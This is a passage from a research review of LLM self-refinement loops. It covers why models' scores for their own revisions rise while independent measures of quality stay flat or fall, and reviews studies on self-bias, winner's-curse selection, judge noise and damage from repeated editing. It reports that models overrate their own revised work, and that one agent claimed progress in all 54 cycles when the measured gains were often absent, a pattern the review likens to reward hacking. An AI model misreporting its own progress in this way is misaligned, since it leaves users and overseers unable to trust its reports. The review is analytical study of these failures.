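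This is the paper's best evidence that the rewritten text itself can inflate scores, because the inflation appeared after a single rewrite, with no feedback, no history and no choice between versions. But it doesn't show that the models were responding to their own style in particular. Clumsy English often signals a mistranslation, and a rewrite that smooths the English removes the signal but keeps the mistake. Any judge that relies on such signals would then score the translation too high, whichever model did the rewriting. Having GPT-4 score Gemini's rewrites and Gemini score GPT-4's would have separated the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues left bias between different models for later work.

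### Picking the best of many samples

Bias also grows without revision. Some training methods have a model write several answers, pick the best by its own scores, and train on that answer. Xu and colleagues tested only the selection step, without training, on translations from Yoruba. The table gives the bias for different numbers of samples.

| Samples per sentence | DeepSeekMoE | Mixtral | LLaMA2-7B |
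|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 16.1 | 10.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| 16 | 18.0 | 16.9 | 20.7 |
| 32 | 18.5 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

The bias is higher with 32 samples than with one for every model, although Mixtral's dipped at four. Xu and colleagues interpret this as self-bias growing under selection. But the measured bias would rise with more samples even if the judge were right on average, because the top-scored sample tends to be one that the judge overrated. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that loops that choose between candidates overestimate their own progress, and the same effect may explain this. The table therefore shows that these models' scores were unreliable measures of quality, but not whether the models favour their own writing.

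A model choosing by its own judgment can also pass over better answers. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested small open models on mathematics and found that the answer a model picked from a set of candidates was worse than the most common answer in that set.

### Why the text or the selection must be responsible

The translation judge is already a fresh judge, so a shared history can't explain a rise of six or eight points. Either the model overrates the kind of text that revision produces, or keeping only higher-scored versions has let the judge's mistakes accumulate. Bias rose in the paraphrase test, which had no selection, and in the sampling test, which had no revision. Either cause can therefore be enough by itself, and the main loop combines them.

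Selection also changes how to read the steady growth in bias over ten rounds. Since the acceptance rule never lets the recorded score fall, bias has to grow if true quality stays flat. The main finding is therefore that true quality stayed flat even though the model scored every accepted revision as an improvement.

This appears to conflict with the essay experiment, where a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 gave revised essays about the same marks as human readers did. Two differences could explain this. The essay loop kept every revision, good or bad, so it could not select scores that were high by chance. Also, a reader can find most of an essay's faults from the text alone, but needs a good knowledge of the other language to find the faults in a translation.

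A test that takes little compute would help separate the two causes in the translation loop. Another copy of the same model would receive the final translations and list the errors again. If the scores drop well below 0, the loop had been accumulating lapses like the one with the mice. If they stay near 0, the model can't detect what is wrong with the text. Xu and colleagues don't report such a test.

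### Larger models and better feedback

Xu and colleagues found two things that reduced self-bias, the first of which was model size. They ran the loop on Yoruba with the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of LLaMA2. Bias kept growing in the later rounds for the two smaller versions but began to level off after the fifth round for the largest. They conclude that larger models resist self-bias better. They may be right, but bias also levels off when a model's scores for its own work reach the top of the scale, and a larger model's final bias will be lower if its translations are better, as happened with GPT-4.

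The second was feedback from a more accurate source. InstructScore is a separate model that compares a translation with a correct reference version and lists the errors. Xu and colleagues gave the author model only the location, type and severity of each error, so it still had to find the right words. Over five rounds, BLEURT scores rose for GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, and bias was much lower than with self-feedback.

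With this help, GPT-4 also corrected its translation of the sentence about mice. Its first revision had the right animal and the right medical result, which raised the human score from −11 to −2. Its second also had the right age and scored −1. GPT-4 could therefore already translate the sentence well, but it needed a judge that could point out its mistakes. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the judge's errors caused the lack of improvement.

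The size of the gain in BLEURT is harder to interpret. BLEURT and InstructScore both compare the translation with a reference, so the feedback pushes the translation towards text that BLEURT scores highly, and BLEURT is no longer a fully independent measure. The human scores for the mice example suggest that the improvement was real, but they cover a single sentence. The feedback also requires a reference translation, and a user who already had a correct translation would not need the loop.

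### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Several newer studies cover parts of it.

The closest study is *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025), in which two small models answered multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects and revised their answers using their own feedback. The researchers measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to its answers, rather than asking it for scores. They then grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The gap widened over the rounds, and by the fifth round high-confidence answers were less accurate than at the start. But one model was Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and the other had only 8 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about today's leading models. Confidence also doesn't always rise. In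 *CritiCal* (2025), repeated self-criticism made a Qwen model more confident and a Llama model less so.

For stronger models, *RefineBench* (2025) provides an independent measure of quality. It checks answers against a list of requirements while a model revises them without outside feedback. From the first turn to the fifth, the pass rate rose from 27.5% to 29.1% for GPT-5 and from 29.5% to 31.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it fell from 23.4% to 21.8% for GPT-4.1. True quality therefore still barely changes when these models revise alone. These results don't show whether the models rate their own work higher over the same turns.

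The starting bias persists in more recent models, at least in translation. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same first author, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each ranked their own translations from low-resource languages first. The study did not have the models revise their translations in a loop.

*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) comes closest to testing a current model in a real loop. The agent, built on a frontier model, repeatedly changed a piece of work and judged whether each change had helped, while a simulation of users that it couldn't access measured the actual effect. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but the measured effect was zero or negative in 56% of them. A stricter model judge could read the whole work and every change, yet 44% of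 the changes it accepted made things worse. That judge made no false reports of progress on a second task, where the work itself contained everything needed to check it. The Yoruba judge also lacked information it needed to check the work, until InstructScore brought some in from a reference the judge could not see. Park and Choi recorded verdicts rather than scores on a scale, so their pilot shows a model that is wrong about its progress from the start, but not whether it becomes more wrong with each round.

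## The view that revision against a model judge works

Defenders of revision loops can accept most of the evidence so far. A judge may score every draft three points too high and still find a real fault for the author model to fix. Their main argument is that finding a fault is easier than writing a text without any. A model writes from beginning to end, so it must choose an opening before it has an ending, whereas a judge reads the whole draft. Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) rely on this idea in *Reward Is Enough*, where they let a model score its own attempts, although they expect a model to improve more with outside feedback. The human scores for GPT-4's essays also rose in the later rounds, which supports the defenders' view.

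### The original gains and who scored them

Madaan and colleagues put the gains from Self-Refine at 5 to 40 percentage points over a single attempt by the same model. These were their 2023 results with GPT-4:

| Task | Scorer | First output | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in a dialogue | GPT-4, choosing between versions | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | GPT-4, choosing between versions | 3.8% | 36.2% |
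| Inventing acronyms | GPT-4, choosing between versions | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Making code readable | GPT-4, counting well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Writing with 20 to 30 given concepts | Program | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Making code faster | Program | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| Mathematics | Answer key | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The figures in the first three rows are the share of head-to-head comparisons each version won, so they don't measure how much better the revisions were. GPT-4 also wrote, criticised and graded the same outputs. But Madaan and colleagues also compared samples of the outputs, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revisions on all three tasks. For dialogue, they chose the revised reply 48% of the time and the original 20%. Independent raters would have been better, but their preferences are evidence of real gains on fairly open-ended work.

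The results scored by programs and answer keys were mixed. Mathematics scores hardly changed, and the largest gain, on writing with given concepts, turned out to have a simpler explanation.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, noticed that the first prompt for that task did not clearly tell the model to use every concept. This requirement became clear only in the feedback step, when the model had to identify missing concepts. With the original prompts, the GPT-3.5 model they tested covered 53.0% of the concepts at first and 61.1% after revision. When they added an instruction to the first prompt to include every concept, coverage rose to 81.8% in a single call, and revision, which took seven calls, lowered it to 75.1%.

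Revision can still help with this task. In the version that Xu and colleagues ran, the first prompt did require every concept, and GPT-3.5's texts still improved. They kept a revision only if it scored higher, which may have filtered out revisions that added one concept but dropped two.

### The objection from reasoning

Huang and colleagues mainly challenged the claim that models can correct their own reasoning. Earlier experiments had reported large gains, but they used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. Huang and colleagues ran the same kind of revision loop with and without the key, for up to two rounds, on school mathematics and multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

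| Model and task | First answer | Two rounds, no answer key | Up to two rounds, answer key stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key helps a great deal because it prevents the model from changing a correct answer. With that protection, even blind guessing would look like self-correction. The everyday-knowledge questions have five options, so two guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers on average. That would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

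Without the key, the result depends on how often revision fixes an answer and how often it spoils one. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a)f > ad.

GPT-4 answered 95.5% of the mathematics problems correctly before revision, so revision could raise its score only if the share of wrong answers it corrected was more than 21 times the share of right answers it made wrong. The required ratio is much lower when the first drafts are weak, which is one reason the same procedure can improve poor work and damage good work.

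Huang and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning is correct. The prompts also contributed. GPT-3.5 had to review its answer and "find problems", which presumes that there are some. When GPT-4 Turbo only had to verify its answer, its accuracy in mathematics went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a loss of one question out of 200. *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) argues in reply that models can correct themselves if the prompt is fair and the sampling has no randomness. But Llama 2 met both conditions in the experiment by Huang and colleagues, and its accuracy in mathematics still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%.

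The second part of the objection is that a revision loop may be a poor use of extra computing even when it beats a single attempt. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's solutions for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

#### What has changed since 2023

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a critical survey, accepts that self-correction can work when a model has reliable outside feedback or has had large-scale training in correcting itself. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites one such training method, SCoRe, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns.

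Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, now do much of this checking inside their first response, which leaves less for later rounds to find. *RefineBench* reports that DeepSeek-R1 often stops in its first turn, doubts a step and tries another approach. In later turns it mostly confirms what it has already written, and its reasoning is about 70% shorter. Across the commercial reasoning models in that benchmark, five turns of unaided revision changed the pass rate by between −0.8 and +2.6 points. Claude Sonnet 4 did correct itself effectively on problems from a mathematics competition, so the title of Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, no longer holds for every model.

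Developers have mostly stopped relying on models to revise their work unaided. Chen and colleagues report that by July 2026, nearly all new systems based their criticism on evidence from outside the model, such as the results of running code or retrieved sources.

### When a second model measures the gain

This evidence leaves open whether revision against a model judge works for creative writing, which has no answer key. Huang and colleagues limited their claim to reasoning. They thought revision might well improve style, because models can judge style better than logic.

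Song and colleagues report some of the largest gains on writing tasks. They gave GPT-4.1 100 problems, each with four unrelated sentences, and asked for a coherent four-paragraph passage in which each paragraph ended with one of the sentences. The same model, under a different prompt, scored each passage from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a fixed reference text. The author model made 50 attempts at each problem. Its prompt included all its earlier attempts and their scores but no written comments, and the instructions alternated between trying something different and building on the best attempts.

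For the final comparison, Song and colleagues used AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. Their method won 59% of comparisons against Reflexion, 78% against a single attempt with long reasoning, 86% against Self-Refine and 94% against the best-scored of 50 independent attempts.

Even with 50 rounds, Self-Refine lost to the new method more often than the single attempt did. When Song and colleagues extended both loops by another 50 rounds, the new method's coherence scores kept rising, while Self-Refine's levelled off and then fell. They suspect that Self-Refine's prompt had grown too long. Self-Refine never received these scores, so GPT-4.1 was in effect a fresh judge of its own revisions when it rated them lower.

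Self-Refine did better with other models. Llama 4 Maverick's unrevised passages won 1% of comparisons with the new method, but after Self-Refine they won 46%. Phi-4's passages won 52% after Self-Refine.

The AlpacaEval judge had no influence on the loop, so in one sense it is independent. Whether it measures quality is another matter. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality q, a taste b that language models share, and a quirk e of one particular scoring prompt. A loop that raises the first judge's score may raise any of the three. A second model doesn't share e, so a rise in its score rules out the quirk, but the rise could still be

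Δq + Δb,

and the loop may have changed only b. If both models like ornate endings, for example, the second will confirm an improvement that human readers don't see.

Song and colleagues note that AlpacaEval's results correlate with human judgments at up to 0.98. That figure describes how well the benchmark ranks whole chatbots on ordinary requests. Like the 80% agreement on chatbot answers, it may not hold for text revised for a high score. The benchmark's standard judge and the author model are also both OpenAI models. The win rates are good evidence that the gain goes beyond one scoring prompt, but they don't show that people would prefer the stories.

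The same paper has firmer evidence from the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player must make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. GPT-4.1 again scored its own steps, but a program checked the solutions. Within 50 attempts, the method found a correct solution to 90% of the problems, compared with 49% for independent attempts and 47% for Self-Refine. A user would still need the program to know which attempt was right, but the model had used its own scores to find solutions that repeated sampling missed.

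### Gains that human readers confirmed

The clearest human confirmation comes from summaries. In *LLM-ReSum*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a loop in which a model judge reads the source document and the summary, then scores the summary from 1 to 5 on clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. If any score is below 4, the author model revises the summary using the judge's reasons. The loop runs for at most three rounds and returns the version with the highest minimum score.

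Three graduate students then compared first and final summaries of 90 news articles, scientific papers and patents, without knowing which was which. (One passage of the paper gives the number of raters as 29.) They preferred the final version overall in 89% of cases, for coverage in 97%, for accuracy in 62% and for clarity in 46%. Agreement between raters was good, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.784, where 1 is perfect agreement.

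The 89% probably overstates what the loop does in ordinary use, because the loop rarely revises anything. For CNN articles, the average accuracy mark rose from 4.49 to 4.51 over all summaries, but from 3.20 to 4.25 among the low-rated ones. If the other summaries didn't change, only about 2% of all summaries can have gained that much. In a random sample, nearly every pair would then be two identical summaries, and the raters could not have preferred one of them so often. The human comparison therefore seems to describe summaries that the loop rewrote. The experiment also didn't test revision without a judge, so the author model might have added the missing content on its own.

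Still, the 97% for coverage is hard to dismiss as a matter of taste. Leaving out a main point is an obvious fault that the judge can find by comparing the summary with the source. Clarity depends more on taste, and the loop gained little or nothing on it.

*AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) deals with more literary writing. The system generates several revisions of a draft and uses a judge model to pick one. The judge was trained on edits that people had made to text, so its preferences had a source other than the author model. Nine professional writers agreed with those preferences 66% of the time, which is well above chance, and 72% of the time when the judge's scores for the two texts were more than a point apart. The paper also says that the results are still far below expert writing.

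A judge can also help just by rejecting bad revisions. In *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), answers revised repeatedly without a judge grew wordier, and the ninth version beat the sixth only 40% of the time. Quality held up better when a judge had to approve each change. In Tan and colleagues' study, human ratings of literary translations improved after revision without a judge, so one round of revision can help on its own, and a judge may be more useful for deciding when to stop.

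The case for stopping early applies to human feedback too. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) tested revisions based on criticism from subject experts and recommends revising an answer only when its estimated quality is too low for the answer to be useful.

### When a judge's feedback helps

*RefineBench* separates the ability to find a fault from the ability to fix it. Its 1,000 problems include law and humanities essays as well as mathematics. GPT-4.1 marks the answers to each problem against a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, mostly drawn from a reference answer. Six specialists with doctorates approved 96% of the checklist items they reviewed.

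Claude Opus 4.1 met every item on its checklist in 18.7% of first answers. By the fifth turn, this rose to 98.4% with feedback that named the missed items, but only to 20.8% without it. The model could evidently make the corrections but could not identify which ones were needed. When feedback covered only half of the checklist, models fixed the faults in that half and made little progress on the rest.

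Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 29.5% to 75.8% when it revised with the checklist but still had to judge its own answer. It wrote its first answer without the checklist, and might have met many of the items in that answer if it had seen them beforehand. Some items may also have given away part of the answer. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the information in the checklist helped than that revising did.

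Some revisions succeed because the feedback gives the author model information it lacked. An answer key, a checklist or a reference translation can do this, as InstructScore's feedback did when GPT-4 corrected its sentence about mice. Prompting the same model a second time adds no such information.

The other successes involve faults that a model can find by rereading the task. It can check whether a summary covers the source, whether a paragraph contains a required word, or whether four numbers make 24. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis that similarly concludes that unaided self-correction has some value for explicit, checkable constraints but much less for open-ended reasoning. Legal essays may also belong here. Claude Opus 4.1 improved by 7.8 points on the law problems without any feedback, compared with 2.1 over the whole benchmark, perhaps because the facts of a legal problem are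 all in the question.

The college essays that GPT-3.5 revised met these conditions only for grammar, where the human scores did keep rising.

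## The view that noisy judging and needless rewriting explain the gap

On the fourth view, much of the trouble comes from rules that require an edit in every round, like the one in the essay experiment. A model that keeps rewriting a decent text will damage some of it, and a loop that keeps the highest-scored version will often keep one that scored too high by chance. Scores can then rise while quality falls, even if the judge is right on average and nothing steers the text towards the judge's weaknesses.

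### Picking the highest score

Suppose ten drafts each deserve a 6, and the judge is right on average but its scores vary with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the ten scores will average about 7.54, because the largest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the judge scores the winning draft again, the new score will average 6. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives the corresponding figures as 1.03 standard deviations for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen.

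Real drafts differ in quality, so picking the one with the top score usually improves quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of s and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of e, only s²/(s² + e²) of the top draft's lead in score reflects higher quality. With s = 0.5 and e = 1, the top-scored of ten drafts leads the average by 1.72 points in score and by 0.34 in quality.

The same calculation applies to a loop that accepts a revision only if it scores higher, as Xu and colleagues' translation loop did. The recorded score is always the highest so far, so even if quality never changes, it is expected to rise by 0.56 standard deviations after one round, 1.27 after five and 1.59 after ten. On a chart, this would look like quick progress that levels off. GPT-4's scores for its own Yoruba translations rose by 6.4 points in ten rounds, and noise with a standard deviation of about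 four points would be enough to produce that rise. This estimate is rough because those scores can't go above 0, but four points is less than the penalty for a single major error.

Selection can also make a text worse. Suppose every revision lowers quality by one point, and the judge's error in comparing the new version with the old has a standard deviation of one point. The judge will wrongly rate the new version higher about 16% of the time. In those cases the revision will seem about half a point better on average, although it is one point worse. A loop with an unbiased judge can therefore make the text worse with each revision it accepts while recording an improvement each time. The decline may slow if the current version keeps its inflated score, because later revisions then have a higher score to beat.

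*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* measured this effect in loops where small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. Each loop kept a rewrite if it raised accuracy on a small test set, and the researchers also checked accuracy on 600 other questions. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites did, depending on the model and the task. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 test questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

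A newer Qwen model that started from a competent instruction did no better. When scored on 16 test questions, its loops appeared to gain 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, but real accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the first and did not change on the second. The noise came from the small number of test questions rather than from a model judge, but selecting versions by noisy scores inflates those scores in either case. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 fresh questions removed the overstatement on average, although a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

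### How noisy the judges are

The size of the effect depends on how much a judge's scores for the same answer vary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models score the same answers 50 times each. Each answer's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, so the best-scored of ten equal answers would look about 0.9 points better than it was. The answers averaged more than 9 out of 10, so the top of the scale probably limited the variation, and noise could be larger for mediocre drafts.

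However, random variation is only part of a judge's error. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, twelve models scored each essay at least three times, and one or two readings were enough to give a consistency of at least 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Averaging more readings made the scores steadier but no more accurate, so most of the error was the same in every reading.

A repeatable judging error can make an overrated draft win as easily as a random one can. When the error is repeatable, a second reading by the same model won't lower the score, because the error will recur. Only a different judge or an independent measure would expose it. Repeatable errors also make the fourth view harder to distinguish from the views it opposes, since a loop that keeps choosing drafts its judge reliably overrates is exploiting the judge, even if unintentionally.

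The assumption that judges are right on average is also doubtful. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge without reference answers overestimated the share of correct answers to competition mathematics problems by about 14 percentage points, even with only one candidate per problem and so no selection.

A judge may also be better at telling good work from bad in general than at ranking versions of the same work. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the top-scored response gave 21% of the gain over random choice that perfect selection would have given. In 67% of comparisons, two responses to the same prompt received identical scores. Asking the judge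 to compare two responses directly raised the share of the gain from 21% to 61% on a matched set of pairs.

Selection on noise can't explain inflation in a loop that keeps every revision, such as the rise in GPT-3.5's essay scores. Each score in such a loop is a single reading, not chosen for being high, and random errors nearly cancel when averaged over many runs. For such loops, the fourth view has to rely on the damage done by rewriting.

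### Damage without a judge

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much damage repeated editing does without a judge. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields and asked them to make edits and then undo them, such as splitting an accounting ledger by type of expense and then merging it back into date order, so a perfect editor would return the original. After 20 edits, the three best models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had lost or corrupted 25% of the content on average, and the average over all 19 models was 50%. The errors were few but severe. Python code was the main exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

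These edits restructured whole documents, so the rate of damage doesn't apply to polishing an essay. But the experiment shows that damage can accumulate even when the model isn't revising for a judge. A short test can also mislead, since the three best models still scored between 94% and 97% after two edits.

Feedback can also lower quality by prompting too much change. In *Feedback as an Interface* (2026), translations scored 83.46 on an automatic metric before refinement and 82.13 after it. The researchers then expressed the judge's criticisms in a lighter and a heavier form. On a subset of the translations, the lighter form led to an average score of 83.30 and the heavier form to 80.67. Since the criticisms were the same, the difference came from how they were expressed.

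### Table recognition

Kim (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, studied how revision can damage output in a loop with a model judge. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite converted a picture of each table into HTML, the code used for web pages, then revised its output seven times, for eight versions in all. The same model judged each version by comparing it with the picture, listing up to five errors and giving a score from 0 to 100. The model saw no earlier history in either role, and the loop kept every revision.

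The independent measure was TEDS, a program that compares the structure and contents of the HTML with a correct version and gives a score from 0 to 1. On 476 tables from company reports (the FinTabNet dataset), average TEDS fell from 0.792 to 0.772, and 44% of the drop came at the first revision. Revision made 41.6% of these tables worse and 23.9% better. On 272 tables from sources such as textbooks and newspapers (OmniDocBench), about a quarter got worse and a fifth got better, but the average barely changed because the gains and losses cancelled out.

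#### Whether the judge's scores rose

Kim doesn't report the judge's average score for each round, so the study doesn't show that scores rose. They had little room to rise, since about 80% of all scores were 95 or higher. A later output beat the first by 20 points or more in only 12 of the 476 FinTabNet tables. If the average stayed level while TEDS fell, that would still count as slight inflation, but it would differ from the pattern in the essays, where the judge's scores rose by several points. Kim's experiment is mainly evidence about why quality falls and why a judge fails to prevent it.

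#### Failure to pick the better versions

Better versions did exist. The table shows how average TEDS compares with the first output under different ways of choosing one of the eight.

| Output chosen | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.0200 | +0.0020 |
| One at random | −0.0143 | +0.0026 |
| Highest judge score, earliest if tied | −0.0062 | +0.0072 |
| Highest judge score, latest if tied | −0.0179 | +0.0052 |
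| Actual best, according to TEDS | +0.0186 | +0.0260 |

On FinTabNet, a user would have done better to keep the first output than to follow the judge. Ties were a large part of the problem. The judge gave the same score to 49% of pairs of different outputs, and to 42% of pairs whose TEDS differed by at least 0.05. Quality declined from round to round, so an early output was likely to be better whatever its score. Choosing the earliest of the tied outputs could therefore look like good judgment even if the scores didn't help. Kim found that this rule did no better than would be expected if the scores carried no information.

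The scores that weren't tied were unreliable too. When the judge scored 312 outputs three times each, with settings meant to remove randomness, all three scores agreed in 69% of cases. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rescored the outputs for 75 tables, and their choices were also worse than the first output on average. Comparing outputs directly had helped Landesberg's judge, but here the judge picked the output with the higher TEDS 48% of the time on FinTabNet and 49% on OmniDocBench, about the rate expected by chance.

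On OmniDocBench, accepting a revision only if it scored at least 20 points higher improved average TEDS by 0.0116, almost half of the attainable gain. But Kim chose that margin after seeing the results, and no margin improved the FinTabNet tables.

#### Different rules for a good table

Many of the losses came from table rows that contain only a section label, which are common in financial reports. The correct versions put the label in the first cell, but the judge flagged this as hiding the table's structure, so the author model turned the label into a full-width heading. Kim checked 48 of the problems the judge flagged and classed 34 as inconsistent with the correct version, mostly because the judge favored a different way of writing HTML.

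A person might find the full-width heading as good or better, and Kim collected no human ratings. Kim points out that scores on a structure-only version of TEDS fell too, but that version uses the same correct answers, so it also penalizes the full-width heading. Some of the fall from 0.792 to 0.772 therefore reflects a disagreement about format, and it's unclear how much of the rest would matter to a reader.

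#### Revision without feedback

Kim also ran a revision-only control, giving the author model just its previous output and a general instruction to improve it. On the 99 tables for which both loops finished, average TEDS fell by 0.0122 both with and without the judge's feedback. The judge's comments therefore seem to have added nothing to the average loss, which is the most direct support for the fourth view.

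The average loss was the same with and without feedback, but the author model changed its output in 46% of revisions with feedback and 16% without it. The average change therefore did about a third as much damage with feedback. Feedback helped the quarter of tables with the worst first outputs (by 0.030 relative to the control) and hurt the quarter with the best (by 0.020). These groups are small, but the pattern is what one would expect if feedback fixes real faults in weak work and creates new ones in good work. The same pattern appeared when Kim tried other author models on 100 tables. Claude Haiku 4.5 began with the lowest TEDS and gained 0.092, while Kimi K2.6 began with the highest and lost 0.064.

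The equality is also less certain than it looks. In two later reruns of revision without feedback, the average loss of 0.0122 disappeared. In a larger rerun on all 476 FinTabNet tables, revision without feedback lowered average TEDS by only 0.003 and severely damaged 3.6% of tables (a drop of more than 0.10), compared with 0.020 and 11.8% for the original loop with feedback. Kim warns against comparing averages from runs at different times, because the model's hosting service may have changed. Still, the experiment can't rule out that feedback made things worse.

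The finding that rewriting alone can do severe damage is better supported. In the larger rerun, the model severely damaged 17 tables that it revised without feedback. When Kim told it to keep the previous HTML unless the picture clearly showed a mistake, the number fell to 4. The instruction didn't improve average quality, and in a smaller test it didn't reliably prevent severe damage when the prompt also included the judge's feedback: 12% of FinTabNet tables were severely damaged with both the instruction and the feedback, compared with 1% with the instruction alone. Kim treats this result as exploratory, but it suggests that a model given feedback may damage good work even when told to leave it alone.

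### Reports on telecom faults

*ASTRA* (Javaji, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on faults in telecom equipment. The system gathers evidence from past support tickets, system logs and technical documents, then drafts a report on the cause and the remedy. A judge marks the draft from 1 to 5 on five criteria. If any mark is 3 or lower, the system looks for more evidence and revises the report.

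Of 987 real tickets, 674 went through all five rounds, which means a first report and four revisions. These were the average scores, out of 5:

| | First report | After one revision | After four revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.26 | 4.34 | 4.36 |
| Technical depth | 4.36 | 3.86 | 3.83 |
| Accuracy | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
| Relevance | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.84 |
| Clarity | 4.91 | 4.93 | 4.93 |

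Technical depth fell by 0.53 points, almost all of it at the first revision, while completeness rose by 0.10. An open model, GPT-OSS 120B, gave these scores, not engineers. It scored all five dimensions by comparing the reports with the engineers' own fault analyses, and for technical depth it also had their debugging notes. The same model had written the reports and judged them inside the loop, without access to those documents. Engineers might disagree with its scores, but if it scored its own reports too high by a constant amount, the measured change would be the same.

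Javaji and colleagues think that the loop steered reports toward broader coverage, and that the author model made room by replacing error codes and parameter values with general explanation. If so, this isn't needless rewriting in the same sense as with the tables, because the revisions broadened coverage in response to the judge's feedback. They also removed specific detail, which the judge's criteria did little to prevent. One criterion was the share of technical identifiers in the report that the evidence supported. A report can raise that share by leaving out doubtful identifiers, which makes it less specific.

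The study can't show which explanation is right, because it has no revision-only control and doesn't report the in-loop judge's scores for each round. The loop also added new evidence between drafts, so more than the wording changed. The 674 tickets were the ones the judge never approved, which probably makes them harder than average.

### What noise and damage leave unexplained

Needless rewriting may explain the late fall in the human scores for GPT-3.5's essays, but it can't explain the rise in the in-loop judge's scores. Damage to a text should lower a judge's score, or leave it unchanged if the judge overlooks the damage.

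The paraphrase test by Xu and colleagues is also hard to explain on this view. Needless rewriting could account for the fall in quality after one rewrite, but the view does not explain why the models' own scores rose. The test involved no selection that could have favoured lucky scores.

The view explains the gap better in loops that keep the highest-scored version. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores raises the recorded score, while needless rewriting prevents or reverses any real gain. Together they produce a result that looks like reward hacking.

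### Separating feedback from rewriting

A revision-only control can test the rest of the view, provided that it measures both scores and quality. Let S be the change in the judge's score since round zero and Q the change in the independent measure, on a comparable scale. Use the subscript F for the loop with feedback and R for the loop without it. The inflation that feedback adds is

(S_F − Q_F) − (S_R − Q_R).

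If noise and needless rewriting fully explain the gap, the inflation added by feedback should be about zero. Suppose that with feedback the score rises by 2 points and quality falls by 0.5, while without feedback the score rises by 0.5 and quality again falls by 0.5. Inflation is then 2.5 points with feedback and 1 point without it, so feedback adds 1.5 points of inflation but has no effect on quality. A study that compared only quality would miss the added inflation. Kim's control had this limitation because the judge never scored the outputs the author model produced without feedback.

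The judge should therefore score both sets of texts in the same way, but its scores for the control should not reach the author model. If the loop keeps only the best-scored versions, the judge should choose between versions in both conditions, so that lucky scores affect both about equally. Both conditions should also use the same number of revisions and the same amount of computing. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving model-written code, found no study of revision for code quality that matched the amount of computing. The studies compared the last version with the first, which can't separate the value of the feedback from that of extra attempts.

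Matching the amount of rewriting is harder, because a model without specific criticism often leaves its text unchanged. Placebo feedback could solve this. In *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) gave small models repairing failed programs either facts from running the code or placebo feedback with the same layout and number of bullet points. The improvement came from concrete evidence of where the program failed.

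When a model revises an essay, the placebo could be the judge's comments on a different essay, which would call for about as much rewriting but have little to do with the text. If quality fell as far with these comments as with the real ones, rewriting would be enough to explain the drop. If the judge's score also rose as far, the content of its criticism could not be what inflated the score.

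## Do judges favour text because they wrote it?

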